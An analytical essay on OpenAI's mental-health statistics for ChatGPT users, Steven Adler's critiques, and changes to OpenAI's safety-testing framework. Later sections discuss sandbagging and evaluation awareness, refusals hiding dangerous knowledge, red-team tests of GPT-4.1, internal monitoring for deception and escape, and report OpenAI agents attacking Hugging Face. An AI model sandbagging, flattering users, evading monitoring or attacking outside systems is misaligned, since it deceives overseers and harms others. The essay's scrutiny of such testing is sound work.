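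To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each problem and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The company then used an automated system to look for the signs in real conversations. The psychosis guide covers less severe signals too, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI described the guides but did not publish them, although it had published its classifier prompts after its earlier research with MIT.

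OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its system makes mistakes. The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. False alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is this rare, as they can in monitoring live chats for delusions.

### From flagged messages to flagged people

OpenAI's shares of messages help to show how large this problem could be. It estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dividing the flagged messages by the flagged users gives:

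flagged messages per flagged user = (0.01% / 0.07%) × messages per average user ≈ 1/7 of what an average user sends

If the average user sent 50 messages a week (an invented figure), a flagged user would send about seven flagged messages. Because OpenAI rounded both shares, the true number could be anywhere from about three to eleven. This is also an average, and a few people write far more. *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong's article for The Atlantic, cites a lawsuit against OpenAI that describes a manic user who received replies to 1,460 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes without sleep. If a few such users sent most of the flagged messages, many of the other flagged users must have sent only one or two.

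Those are the users most likely to be false alarms. Suppose that the system wrongly flags one ordinary message in every 100,000, and that a single flagged message is enough for OpenAI to count the person who sent it. Among users who send 50 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.05%:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0005

With 800 million users, 400,000 people would be flagged by mistake, or about 70% of the 560,000, even though only one flagged message in ten would be an error. This happens because a few people send most of the messages with real warning signs, while the errors are spread thinly over everybody else.

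OpenAI could avoid many false alarms by counting only users with several flagged messages. It may already do so, but it has not published its rule. The system could also miss people. If it found only half of the people in trouble and raised no false alarms, the true number would be 1.1 million. OpenAI's estimate is the best available because nobody else has the logs, but without the system's error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether it is several times too high or too low.

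### How much ChatGPT's replies improved

When OpenAI published the estimates, it also reported that ChatGPT had improved. It had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October after working with more than 170 clinicians, and it said the update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The company supported this claim with three kinds of evidence.

| Area | Cut in substandard replies in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Cut in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Share of hard test cases passed, August to October |
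|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% |

The rise from 27% to 92% is the most striking result but probably the least informative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built these tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Choosing cases this way can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose that a model fails any hard prompt 30% of the time, at random, and that testers keep only the prompts it failed. If they run the same model again, it will fail about 30% of those prompts, and the failure rate will seem to have fallen by 70%. OpenAI's gain is too large for this to explain all of it, but the choice of cases may explain some. Scores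 on OpenAI's existing tests rose much less, from 87.4% to 93.3% for suicidal intent and from 80.5% to 89% for self-harm instructions. Language models graded the replies.

The clinicians' ratings are more persuasive because people with relevant training read the replies. They found a smaller improvement, a 39% cut that leaves 61% of the undesired replies in place. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If each of them had rated half the replies as undesirable, chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. OpenAI called the agreement fair. Experts often differ about what ChatGPT should say to someone in distress, which limits how precisely anyone can measure improvement.

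The drop in bad answers during real use would matter most to users, but OpenAI gave it only as a percentage, without the starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many people ChatGPT still answers badly. If ChatGPT had answered 10% of the flagged psychosis and mania users badly in August, a 65% cut would leave 3.5%, or about 20,000 people a week. If it had answered 40% badly, 14% would remain, or about 78,000 people a week.

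### Adler's essay: what he saw in 2021

Adler's essay also addressed a product decision. On 14 October 2025, Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental-health problems associated with ChatGPT and would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations with it, possibly from December. According to Fortune (2025), the announcement came a day after California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict AI companion chatbots.

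In the version of the essay that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, Adler recalls that in the spring of 2021, when he led product safety, his team discovered that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game, which used OpenAI's models, had filled with sexual fantasies. Some involved children or violent abductions. Players started some of these stories and the AI started others. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd.

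OpenAI debated for months how much freedom to give users, then banned erotic uses of its models. Adler writes that the company worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, especially users already struggling with their mental health, and lacked the tools to manage this safely. He says it did not object to erotica in itself.

Adler led the team, so he is a good witness to what it found in 2021 and why OpenAI banned erotica. His account therefore helps identify what the company would need to have solved before lifting the ban. But it cannot show whether OpenAI had the right tools four years later. By then the company could detect signs of attachment automatically, had clinicians to consult and was planning to check users' ages.

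The rest of Adler's evidence about harm comes from lawsuits and the press, and it varies in strength. DT Next's condensed reprint of his essay says a 35-year-old man ended his life after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he loved. Transformer reports that police shot the man after he allegedly charged at them with a knife, and that he believed OpenAI had killed the persona. The discrepancy may come from the condensing rather than from Adler, but it matters because the man's belief doesn't establish that OpenAI shut anything down.

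### The argument over adult content

Adler argues that OpenAI should prove its claim that the problems were under control before acting on it. Altman offered little evidence on 14 October, but by the time the essay appeared OpenAI had offered some, including the 80% cut in substandard replies to users who seemed too reliant on ChatGPT. Of OpenAI's results, this is the most relevant to erotic chat, but the company collected the data while ChatGPT did not allow erotica, and people may become attached in other ways when it does.

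Other critics worried mainly about children. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban said the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks. Adler's concern would remain even if the age checks worked perfectly, because lonely or manic adults would pass them.

Ordinary and erotic chats are also harder to separate than a setting for adults suggests. Alex Cardinell, who runs the AI companion service Nomi, told Fortune that people's platonic relationships with chatbots may turn romantic. He would not guess how many of his users have erotic conversations, because his company does not monitor for them. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages were linked to longer conversations, which is consistent with Adler's worry about attachment.

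OpenAI was able to test whether erotic chat increases attachment. It could randomly give the feature to some adults who wanted it, withhold it from the others for a few months, and compare the share in each group who showed signs of heightened attachment. That share was 0.15% among all weekly users in October. Detecting a rise to 0.20% would take about 110,000 users in each group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million users. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker, because people who choose erotic chat may already be more attached than others.

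### Figures that outsiders could check

Adler also asks for regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter. He points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish similar reports on other safety matters, though he concedes that such reports are imperfect. He called OpenAI's disclosure a small step and criticised it for leaving out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved.

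This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI did compare its October model with the August one and with GPT-4o, so readers could see some change in how ChatGPT responded. But it gave no earlier figures for the share of users in distress, which readers would need to tell whether the problem was growing. The number of people affected can rise even when the share does not. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If 0.07% of them had shown signs of psychosis or mania, that would have been 350,000 people, and user growth alone would have raised the number to 560,000 by October.

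The share can also change for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's behaviour. Raicu cites an earlier OpenAI statement that by May 2025 user numbers were growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. New users may differ from old ones in age, health and how they write about distress. A useful report would therefore separate new users from established ones, and give figures by age group and country where this would not identify anyone.

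OpenAI warned that its tools would keep changing and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It could address this by running the old and new definitions on the same sample of conversations whenever it makes a change, and publishing both results. Otherwise, a company could lower its published figure by narrowing a definition, and outsiders could not tell this from a real improvement. An independent auditor with access to a sample could also check the error rates, which would make the figures more credible than publishing them more often would.

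OpenAI made a narrower commitment to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests show how a new model answers prompts that OpenAI has chosen, not how many users are in distress. In *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* (June 2026), Mills Rodrigo still found that the public, clinicians and policymakers lacked basic information, and blamed the companies' secrecy.

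### Whether the numbers fit ordinary illness

Many people have delusions without a chatbot's help, so some of ChatGPT's users will too. Masley (2025) made this argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, published in June 2025, four months before OpenAI's disclosure. He used what he admitted were rough guesses. One of the headlines he was answering claimed that tens of thousands of AI users believed ChatGPT was God. Even 50,000 believers would have been one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, and religious delusions are common in psychotic illness.

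OpenAI's own figure can also be compared with the rate of psychosis in the general population. A survey of 7,076 people in the Netherlands, done long before chatbots, found that 1.5% had met the criteria for a psychotic disorder at some point, and 4.2% had experienced hallucinations or delusions. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled them, 12 million would have had a psychotic disorder. The 560,000 users OpenAI flagged would be about one in 21 of that group. One in 21 could quite possibly show signs of illness in their messages in a given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

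This comparison shows only that ordinary illness could account for the whole figure. It would look the same if ChatGPT had made 50,000 of the 560,000 people ill. The Dutch rate also covers a lifetime, while OpenAI's covers a week, and people in the middle of an episode may use ChatGPT much more than usual or not at all.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count only the cases that involve AI. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he surveyed his readers about themselves and people close to them, and scaled up from their answers. He estimated that AI psychosis affects one person in 100,000 a year on a strict definition and one in 10,000 on a loose one. Asking people about their acquaintances is a sensible way to look for something rare, because each answer covers many people.

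Such a survey still finds very few cases of a rare event. If 4,000 readers each answered for 100 acquaintances, they would cover 400,000 people and, at the strict rate, know of about four cases. Chance could easily have made that two or seven. Readers of a blog that often discusses AI probably know more heavy users than most people do, which would raise the estimate, though families often hide breakdowns, which would lower it.

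Alexander's range implies 8,000 to 80,000 cases a year among 800 million users, while OpenAI's figure is 560,000 in a single week. The figures are compatible because OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, and Alexander tried to count only people whose delusions grew out of using AI. If both are roughly right, ChatGPT did not cause the illness of most of the people OpenAI flagged, but how it responded to them still mattered.

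### Causing an illness or making it worse

Clinicians who have commented on the cases mostly doubt that a chatbot alone can make a healthy person psychotic. Researchers at Columbia University told Columbia Magazine that they had no reason to think it could, and suspected that the people who reportedly had breakdowns were already vulnerable. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, takes a similar view in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. He thinks doctors should ask patients about AI as they ask about alcohol and lack of sleep, both of which can aggravate psychosis. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, worries most about people whose age and circumstances already put them at risk.

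The commentators differ about why chatbots would have this effect. Ragy Girgis, one of the Columbia researchers, thinks that a chatbot feels like a personal acquaintance, and that people tend to believe what acquaintances tell them. Alexander suggests almost the reverse, that people take being called a genius more seriously from a supposedly rational machine than from a drinking buddy, who may be joking. Making ChatGPT less like a person should help if Girgis is right, but could make it more convincing if Alexander is, in which case it would be better to make the chatbot openly uncertain.

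*Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, proposes a mechanism that could include both. Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In the paper's account, the user's biases and the chatbot's tendency to agree reinforce each other, so that each message makes the next more extreme. The risk would be greater for people who have few others to talk to, or whose illness already makes it hard to revise beliefs or test them against reality. The paper gives reasons to expect harm but does not measure how much there is.

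Whether chatbots start illnesses or prolong them affects which statistics could detect the harm. For a stable population:

share of people ill in a given week ≈ new cases per week as a share of the population × average length of an episode in weeks

If ten people in every million fall ill each week and stay ill for ten weeks, 100 in a million are ill at any time. If chatbots lengthened each episode to 15 weeks, that number would rise to 150, though no more people would be falling ill than before. Emergency departments that saw each patient once, at the start, would report no change, but OpenAI would see its weekly share rise by half if it tracked the figure. The trend that Adler asked for would be useful because it could reveal a harm that hospital data would miss.

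### What clinical research can add

A cohort study would be the standard way to measure the effect. Researchers would recruit people without psychosis, record their chatbot use and their existing risk, and follow them to see who became ill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about:

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 30 people in 100,000 would normally develop psychosis in a year, and chatbots raised that to 31, a study would need about 48 million people in each group to detect the difference. If researchers instead recruited patients whom doctors considered at high risk, and chatbots raised their yearly rate from 10% to 13%, about 1,800 in each group would be enough. These rates are invented too. Studies of people already in psychiatric care are therefore much more likely to produce a conclusive result, though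 it would apply only to people like them.

One such project would study patients in detail instead of comparing large groups. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to link patients' chat logs to their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The dates in both would help establish whether a patient stopped sleeping before or after the chats became strange, which Brooks's transcript could not show. The researchers hope to find markers that companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents. They will not be able to estimate how common the problem is, because they will see only patients who agreed to share their chats.

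Researchers without access to patients or company data have used simulations. A team at MIT took 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition. The team had language models play the users in more than 2,000 scenarios based on these cases. A co-author with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and another model then sorted the conversations into types of harm. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Wong this was a first step in the absence of better data. The results, which had not been peer reviewed, can help identify which kinds of conversation deserve attention, but the scenarios all start from cases that had already gone badly.

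Work published in 2026 focuses more on how chatbots answer than on how many people they harm. *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) uses 112 short descriptions of psychiatric cases to measure how often chatbots treat an emergency as less urgent than it is. Testing all 15 on the same cases allows a comparison between companies, which OpenAI's tests of its own models do not. The researchers work at British universities, the UK's AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI, so the study is independent of OpenAI but not of the industry. Each chatbot is given each case only once, which suits a person who describes an emergency and asks what to do. It is a poor match for someone like Brooks, whose emergency arose from weeks of conversation.

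*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper from King's College London, argues that researchers should judge a chatbot's safety over the course of a conversation, not only at its end. This matters for interpreting OpenAI's October claim that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. If that means they handle 95% of conversations properly from start to finish, it is a good result. If it means that 95% of individual replies are acceptable, a conversation with 100 replies would contain about five bad ones, and fewer than one such conversation in 100 would contain none (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%). Five scattered mistakes might do little harm to most people, but five in a row, each building on the one before, could start a delusion.

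## What OpenAI tests before release and what it discloses

OpenAI published its October 2025 figures on users in distress without the error rates outsiders needed to judge them. Adler had raised similar problems that spring with the company's tests for much larger harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. He argued that AI companies should test the most capable versions of their models, and that OpenAI had promised to do this but had published little evidence that it had. He wrote related posts in April on internal monitoring and a minimum testing period.

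Readers can check much of this against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does at each level. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, during the dispute.

### How refusals can hide what a model knows

OpenAI trains its chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so the public version of a model can score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being ignorant. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions about dangerous biology but refuses 70% of the questions. If it is equally likely to refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer, then:

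score = share it knows × share it answers = 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%

The 18% mostly measures refusal. Anyone who got past the refusals, as Labenz did with an early GPT-4, would have a model that gets 60% right.

In practice the tester doesn't know whether the model refuses questions it could answer as often as ones it couldn't. If it could answer none of the questions it refuses, its true ability is 18%. If it could answer all of them, its true ability is 88%. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would narrow that range, but asking ten times as many questions would not.

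Even tests of a version without refusals may understate what a determined person could get from the model. Such a person could write better prompts, connect the model to tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected data. Invented scores illustrate how each step could change the result.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| As the public gets it | 18% |
| Without refusals | 60% |
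| Without refusals, with better prompts and tools | 67% |
| All of the above, fine-tuned on the subject | 76% |

A company that treats 70% as the danger level and stops at the third version would report that its model was safe, because only the last version crosses that level.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a particular dangerous task. He called that vision "truly laudable and great", but he could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether it was following through. A commenter named Daniel, whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning colleagues then that the work would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. His colleagues agreed that it eventually would.

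Another commenter objected that nobody can test a model's most capable version before release, because people keep building better tools around it afterwards. Someone replied that this was generally right, but that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023 and in 2025

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case" of each model, without safeguards and including "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". It would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled.

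On 12 April 2025 the Financial Times published a report by Cristina Criddle, which Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. She found that OpenAI had kept its fine-tuning promise only in a limited way, by fine-tuning an older and less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score if fine-tuned. Adler told her that if OpenAI was not following through, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could do, and that its reports made them transparent. It did not name a newer model that it had fine-tuned for such a test.

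Three days later the company published version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Test versions without safeguards | Test a version that almost never refuses |
| Fine-tuning | Test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Match the test to the access attackers would have, "e.g." by fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |
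| Timing | Throughout training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before major new deployments, and earlier if forecasts point to a severe risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the results at intervals that OpenAI sets | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it needs deeper testing, "when available and feasible" |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Handled outside the framework |

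Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can fine-tune it. Under the new wording, the only case in which OpenAI clearly expects to fine-tune a model is when it plans to release the weights. The "e.g." leaves OpenAI free to fine-tune in other cases but no longer commits it to doing so.

OpenAI attached a log of twelve changes to the new version. The log includes dropping persuasion and giving safety drills a lower priority, but omits the narrower promises on fine-tuning, compute and audits. The closest entry describes the new approach to drawing out a model's abilities as providing "more detail". CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* quotes Adler's response on X. He accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned tests were needed, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he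 wrote, "I'd like OpenAI to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". The two documents support him on this point.

They also show that the new version addresses the biggest gap in the invented example, between 18% and 60%, because OpenAI still promises to test a model that almost never refuses, using the best available prompts and tools. Since April 2025, Adler's criticism has applied mainly to the last row of that table.

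METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, reviewed three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three included evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. Companies can mean different things by similar promises, and Adler and OpenAI disagreed about whether "full" includes fine-tuning.

### Whether a closed model needs fine-tuned tests

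OpenAI's narrower rule is sensible because a closed model stays on the company's computers. Ordinary users cannot retrain it at will, and testing an attack that nobody can carry out would overstate the danger. Fine-tuned tests are also expensive. People familiar with them told Criddle that they require outside experts, specially built datasets, time from OpenAI's own engineers, and a lot of computing power.

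However, someone could steal the weights. In 2023 OpenAI said that its tests of models without safeguards would guide how tightly it protected those models. The security team can't learn what a thief could do with a model from a test limited to what a paying customer can do.

Testing a fine-tuned model also gives early warning. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. If a fine-tuned model crosses the danger level today, the next model may well cross it without fine-tuning, and the company would have had several months to prepare.

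Another reason is that a model might do worse on a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness makes this more plausible, since a model that recognises a test could in principle hold back. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning the model on correct answers, because a model that was hiding an ability should improve very quickly. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research and says it will either use methods that overcome it or assume a cautiously high score.

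Testing an older model, as OpenAI did, cannot replace any of this. Suppose fine-tuning raised an old model's score from 30% to 46%. A newer model that starts at 67% might also gain 16 points, but it might gain more because it improves faster from the same data, or less because its earlier training already covered most of the same material. It needs only three more points to reach the danger level in the example, so the older model's result cannot establish whether fine-tuning would take the newer one to that level.

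OpenAI showed in August 2025 that it could do this testing. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to estimate the worst harm someone could cause by training them further. They trained the models to stop refusing requests, which did not make them less capable, and separately trained them to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's other tracked risk, because the models were not close to a high level of capability in it and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

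The fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High danger threshold in both areas. OpenAI had run the kind of test Adler asked for, and on a current model instead of an old one. But the reassurance depends on o3's rating. OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025 under the new framework, which did not commit the company to fine-tuning a closed model. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviewed the test results and found neither model High in any category.

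### GPT-4.1 and the missing safety report

Safety tests protect the public better if outsiders can see what the company did. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, without a system card. The company said the models were not "cutting edge", according to Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*.

When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, which applies to any release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold". It also cited a 2023 post in which it limited its safety commitments to models more powerful than the industry's current best.

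The first of these references doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI describes the o3 launch in its system card as the first under version 2 of the framework, so GPT-4.1 came out under version 1. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke a written promise, though. In version 1, the company committed to running tests and sharing the results with its leaders and board, but not to publishing a report on each model. In version 2, it promises to publish results for "major deployments" but doesn't define that term.

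OpenAI's reasoning also has a practical weakness. A company needs evidence to say that a model has no plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level. If that evidence comes from tests, publishing the results takes little effort. If OpenAI instead judged that the model resembled earlier ones, a short statement would have let outsiders assess that judgement.

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, built a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security rules, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same instructions, and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. It concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the existing instructions did not help. Rewriting the instructions from scratch worked better but took the team four to five hours.

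The threefold increase doesn't by itself show how serious this was, because it could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. SplxAI also had a commercial interest. Its test measured how well a business chatbot sticks to its rules, while the framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The test does show that GPT-4.1 could behave quite differently from GPT-4o under the same instructions, which companies planning to switch would have wanted to know. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many to switch because OpenAI kept comparing the two models in its marketing.

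In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticises the framework for covering only specific, named and measurable threats. The April 2025 sycophancy update illustrates his point. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and a model that flatters people would not count as a severe harm under the framework, however many users it affected.

### How long testers get

Eight people told Criddle that OpenAI had cut testing time from several months to days. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some o3 testers had less than a week. METR wrote that it had tested o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks" and that more thorough tests would probably reveal more.

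A simple model shows how much the time could matter. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes testers 60 days to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any given day. (The tester's two months suggested the figure, but the average is invented.) Then:

chance of finding it within t days = 1 − e^(−t/60)

That gives 11% for one week, 30% for three weeks and 95% for six months.

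OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Automation could make up for much of the loss from shorter testing. If it made the search ten times faster, a week of testing would find the ability 69% of the time. The search would have to be about 26 times faster for a week to match six months. Automated tests can run in parallel, but studies with people can go only as fast as the participants work. For example, a few days would not be enough to properly run a test that OpenAI sketched in its 2023 framework, in which trained biologists try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some with GPT and a search engine and others with a search engine alone.

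Criddle also reported that OpenAI ran some safety tests on near-final versions of its models, known as checkpoints, and then improved the models before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released versions. That may well be right, but a company can easily check by quickly rerunning its automated tests on the final model, and it can publish both sets of scores. The 2025 framework covers small updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company that doesn't test an update may not notice such an increase.

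### A minimum testing period

Adler proposed answering this pressure with a rule for everyone. He summarised the idea in the subtitle of his 16 April post: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." Two weeks later, in his post on the "race to the top", he called for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor".

The logic resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose to test for either three months or one week, and each gets the following benefit (in invented units) depending on both choices.

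| | Rival tests for three months | Rival tests for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for three months | 3 | 1 |
| Company tests for one week | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by testing for one week, whatever its rival does. Both therefore test for a week and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if they tested for three months. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that tests for three months while its rival tests for one week gets only 1. A minimum testing period removes the one-week option, so both get 3.

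The rule works only if it binds every serious competitor. If a third company in another country could still release after a week, it would gain an advantage, and the first two would have a reason to lobby against the rule. A company could also leave its model untouched for most of the three months, because the rule sets a minimum time rather than a minimum amount of testing. Regulators could reduce this problem by starting the period only when testers receive the final version, which would also settle the dispute about checkpoints. They would still have to decide which models the rule covers, which is open to dispute, as GPT-4.1 shows.

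OpenAI's framework reflects the pressure to match rivals that Adler described to The Cognitive Revolution. In the 2025 version, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, it must confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are an improvement on an informal habit, but OpenAI could still lower its standards in response to a careless rival, as long as they stayed slightly above the rival's.

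### Models that only the company uses

A testing period before release does not address the risks from models that a company already uses internally. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Adler pointed out that AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. He compared these companies to biology laboratories rather than to car makers, which can drive a prototype around their own sites without endangering anybody outside. Something dangerous could escape from an AI company, and a model that helps write the security code might make its own escape easier. One commenter thought an aircraft test flight would be a better comparison. Adler replied that he had also wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be impossible to undo.

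Adler wanted companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models, search the logs for signs of deception, and follow up on what they found. He thought they would soon also need systems that could step in while a model was working. He relied on public documents for his view that companies were mostly not doing this. They may have monitored more than they published, as he conceded when he advised readers to assume a lack of monitoring unless a company specifically said otherwise.

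Eleven days after his post, OpenAI set out some of these measures in the new framework. It covers agents that the company uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Its examples include recording every action an agent takes in a database that nobody can edit, reviewing the records, and making some actions wait for human approval. These are close to Adler's two proposals, but OpenAI warns that they are not a checklist of what it will do. OpenAI's own agents did misbehave in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face.

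### What OpenAI publishes now, and what the law requires

OpenAI still publishes system cards for its most advanced models. It released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The changes clarify which behavioural tests staff built after training the model, and how one of them, a honeypot test, relates to the training and to the Hugging Face attack. A honeypot test gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave and records whether it does. If the model met similar situations in training, a good result may show only that it learned how to behave in those situations. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

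An outside critic would want limits like these on record, and OpenAI deserves credit for adding them. But anyone who relied on the card in its first six days didn't have them.

The company has also changed who does the testing. The 2023 framework gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of running evaluations and reporting every month to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version has no monthly report. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned the team's work on areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI did not dispute the arrangement but denied having disbanded the team, and said that the research leaders for each risk all report to its head of safety. Specialists inside larger teams may have more influence over how engineers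 build a model, but they may also find it harder to object to a launch that their own managers want.

The law now requires some disclosure. According to METR's summary of the rules, developers covered by California's SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow their own safety frameworks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and larger developers must also give it their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. This partly meets Adler's request on internal monitoring, though the assessments go to state officials rather than the public. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires safety tests of the most powerful models, and OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply. It uses the legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework keeps OpenAI's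 own definitions.

California's penalty gives the exact wording of a company's framework legal weight. A developer that promises to fine-tune every model and then doesn't could be fined, but one that promises to do so where appropriate probably could not. This gives companies a reason to write looser promises, so changes like those of April 2025 deserve attention. The fine is small, since a million dollars is 1/300,000 of the $300 billion at which the Financial Times put OpenAI's value in April 2025.

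None of these provisions lets an outside tester stop a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers with short deadlines and limited access, which companies grant voluntarily. As a result, said Chan, one of the people interviewed, "you have to stay on their good side". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for national rules cannot block a release. Under a plan Anthropic published eight days later, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

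### David Robinson's account

Adler's inside knowledge ends in November 2024, before most of these events. David Robinson left OpenAI much later. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express. He published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic in October 2026.

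Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed. This supports Adler's claim that speed undermines safety work, and Robinson was responsible for the documents that Adler was reading from outside. He was also criticising a system he had helped to build, so it is harder to dismiss him as someone who never accepted OpenAI's approach. But the two men are not fully independent witnesses, because they worked at the company at the same time for more than a year and may have formed some of their views together.

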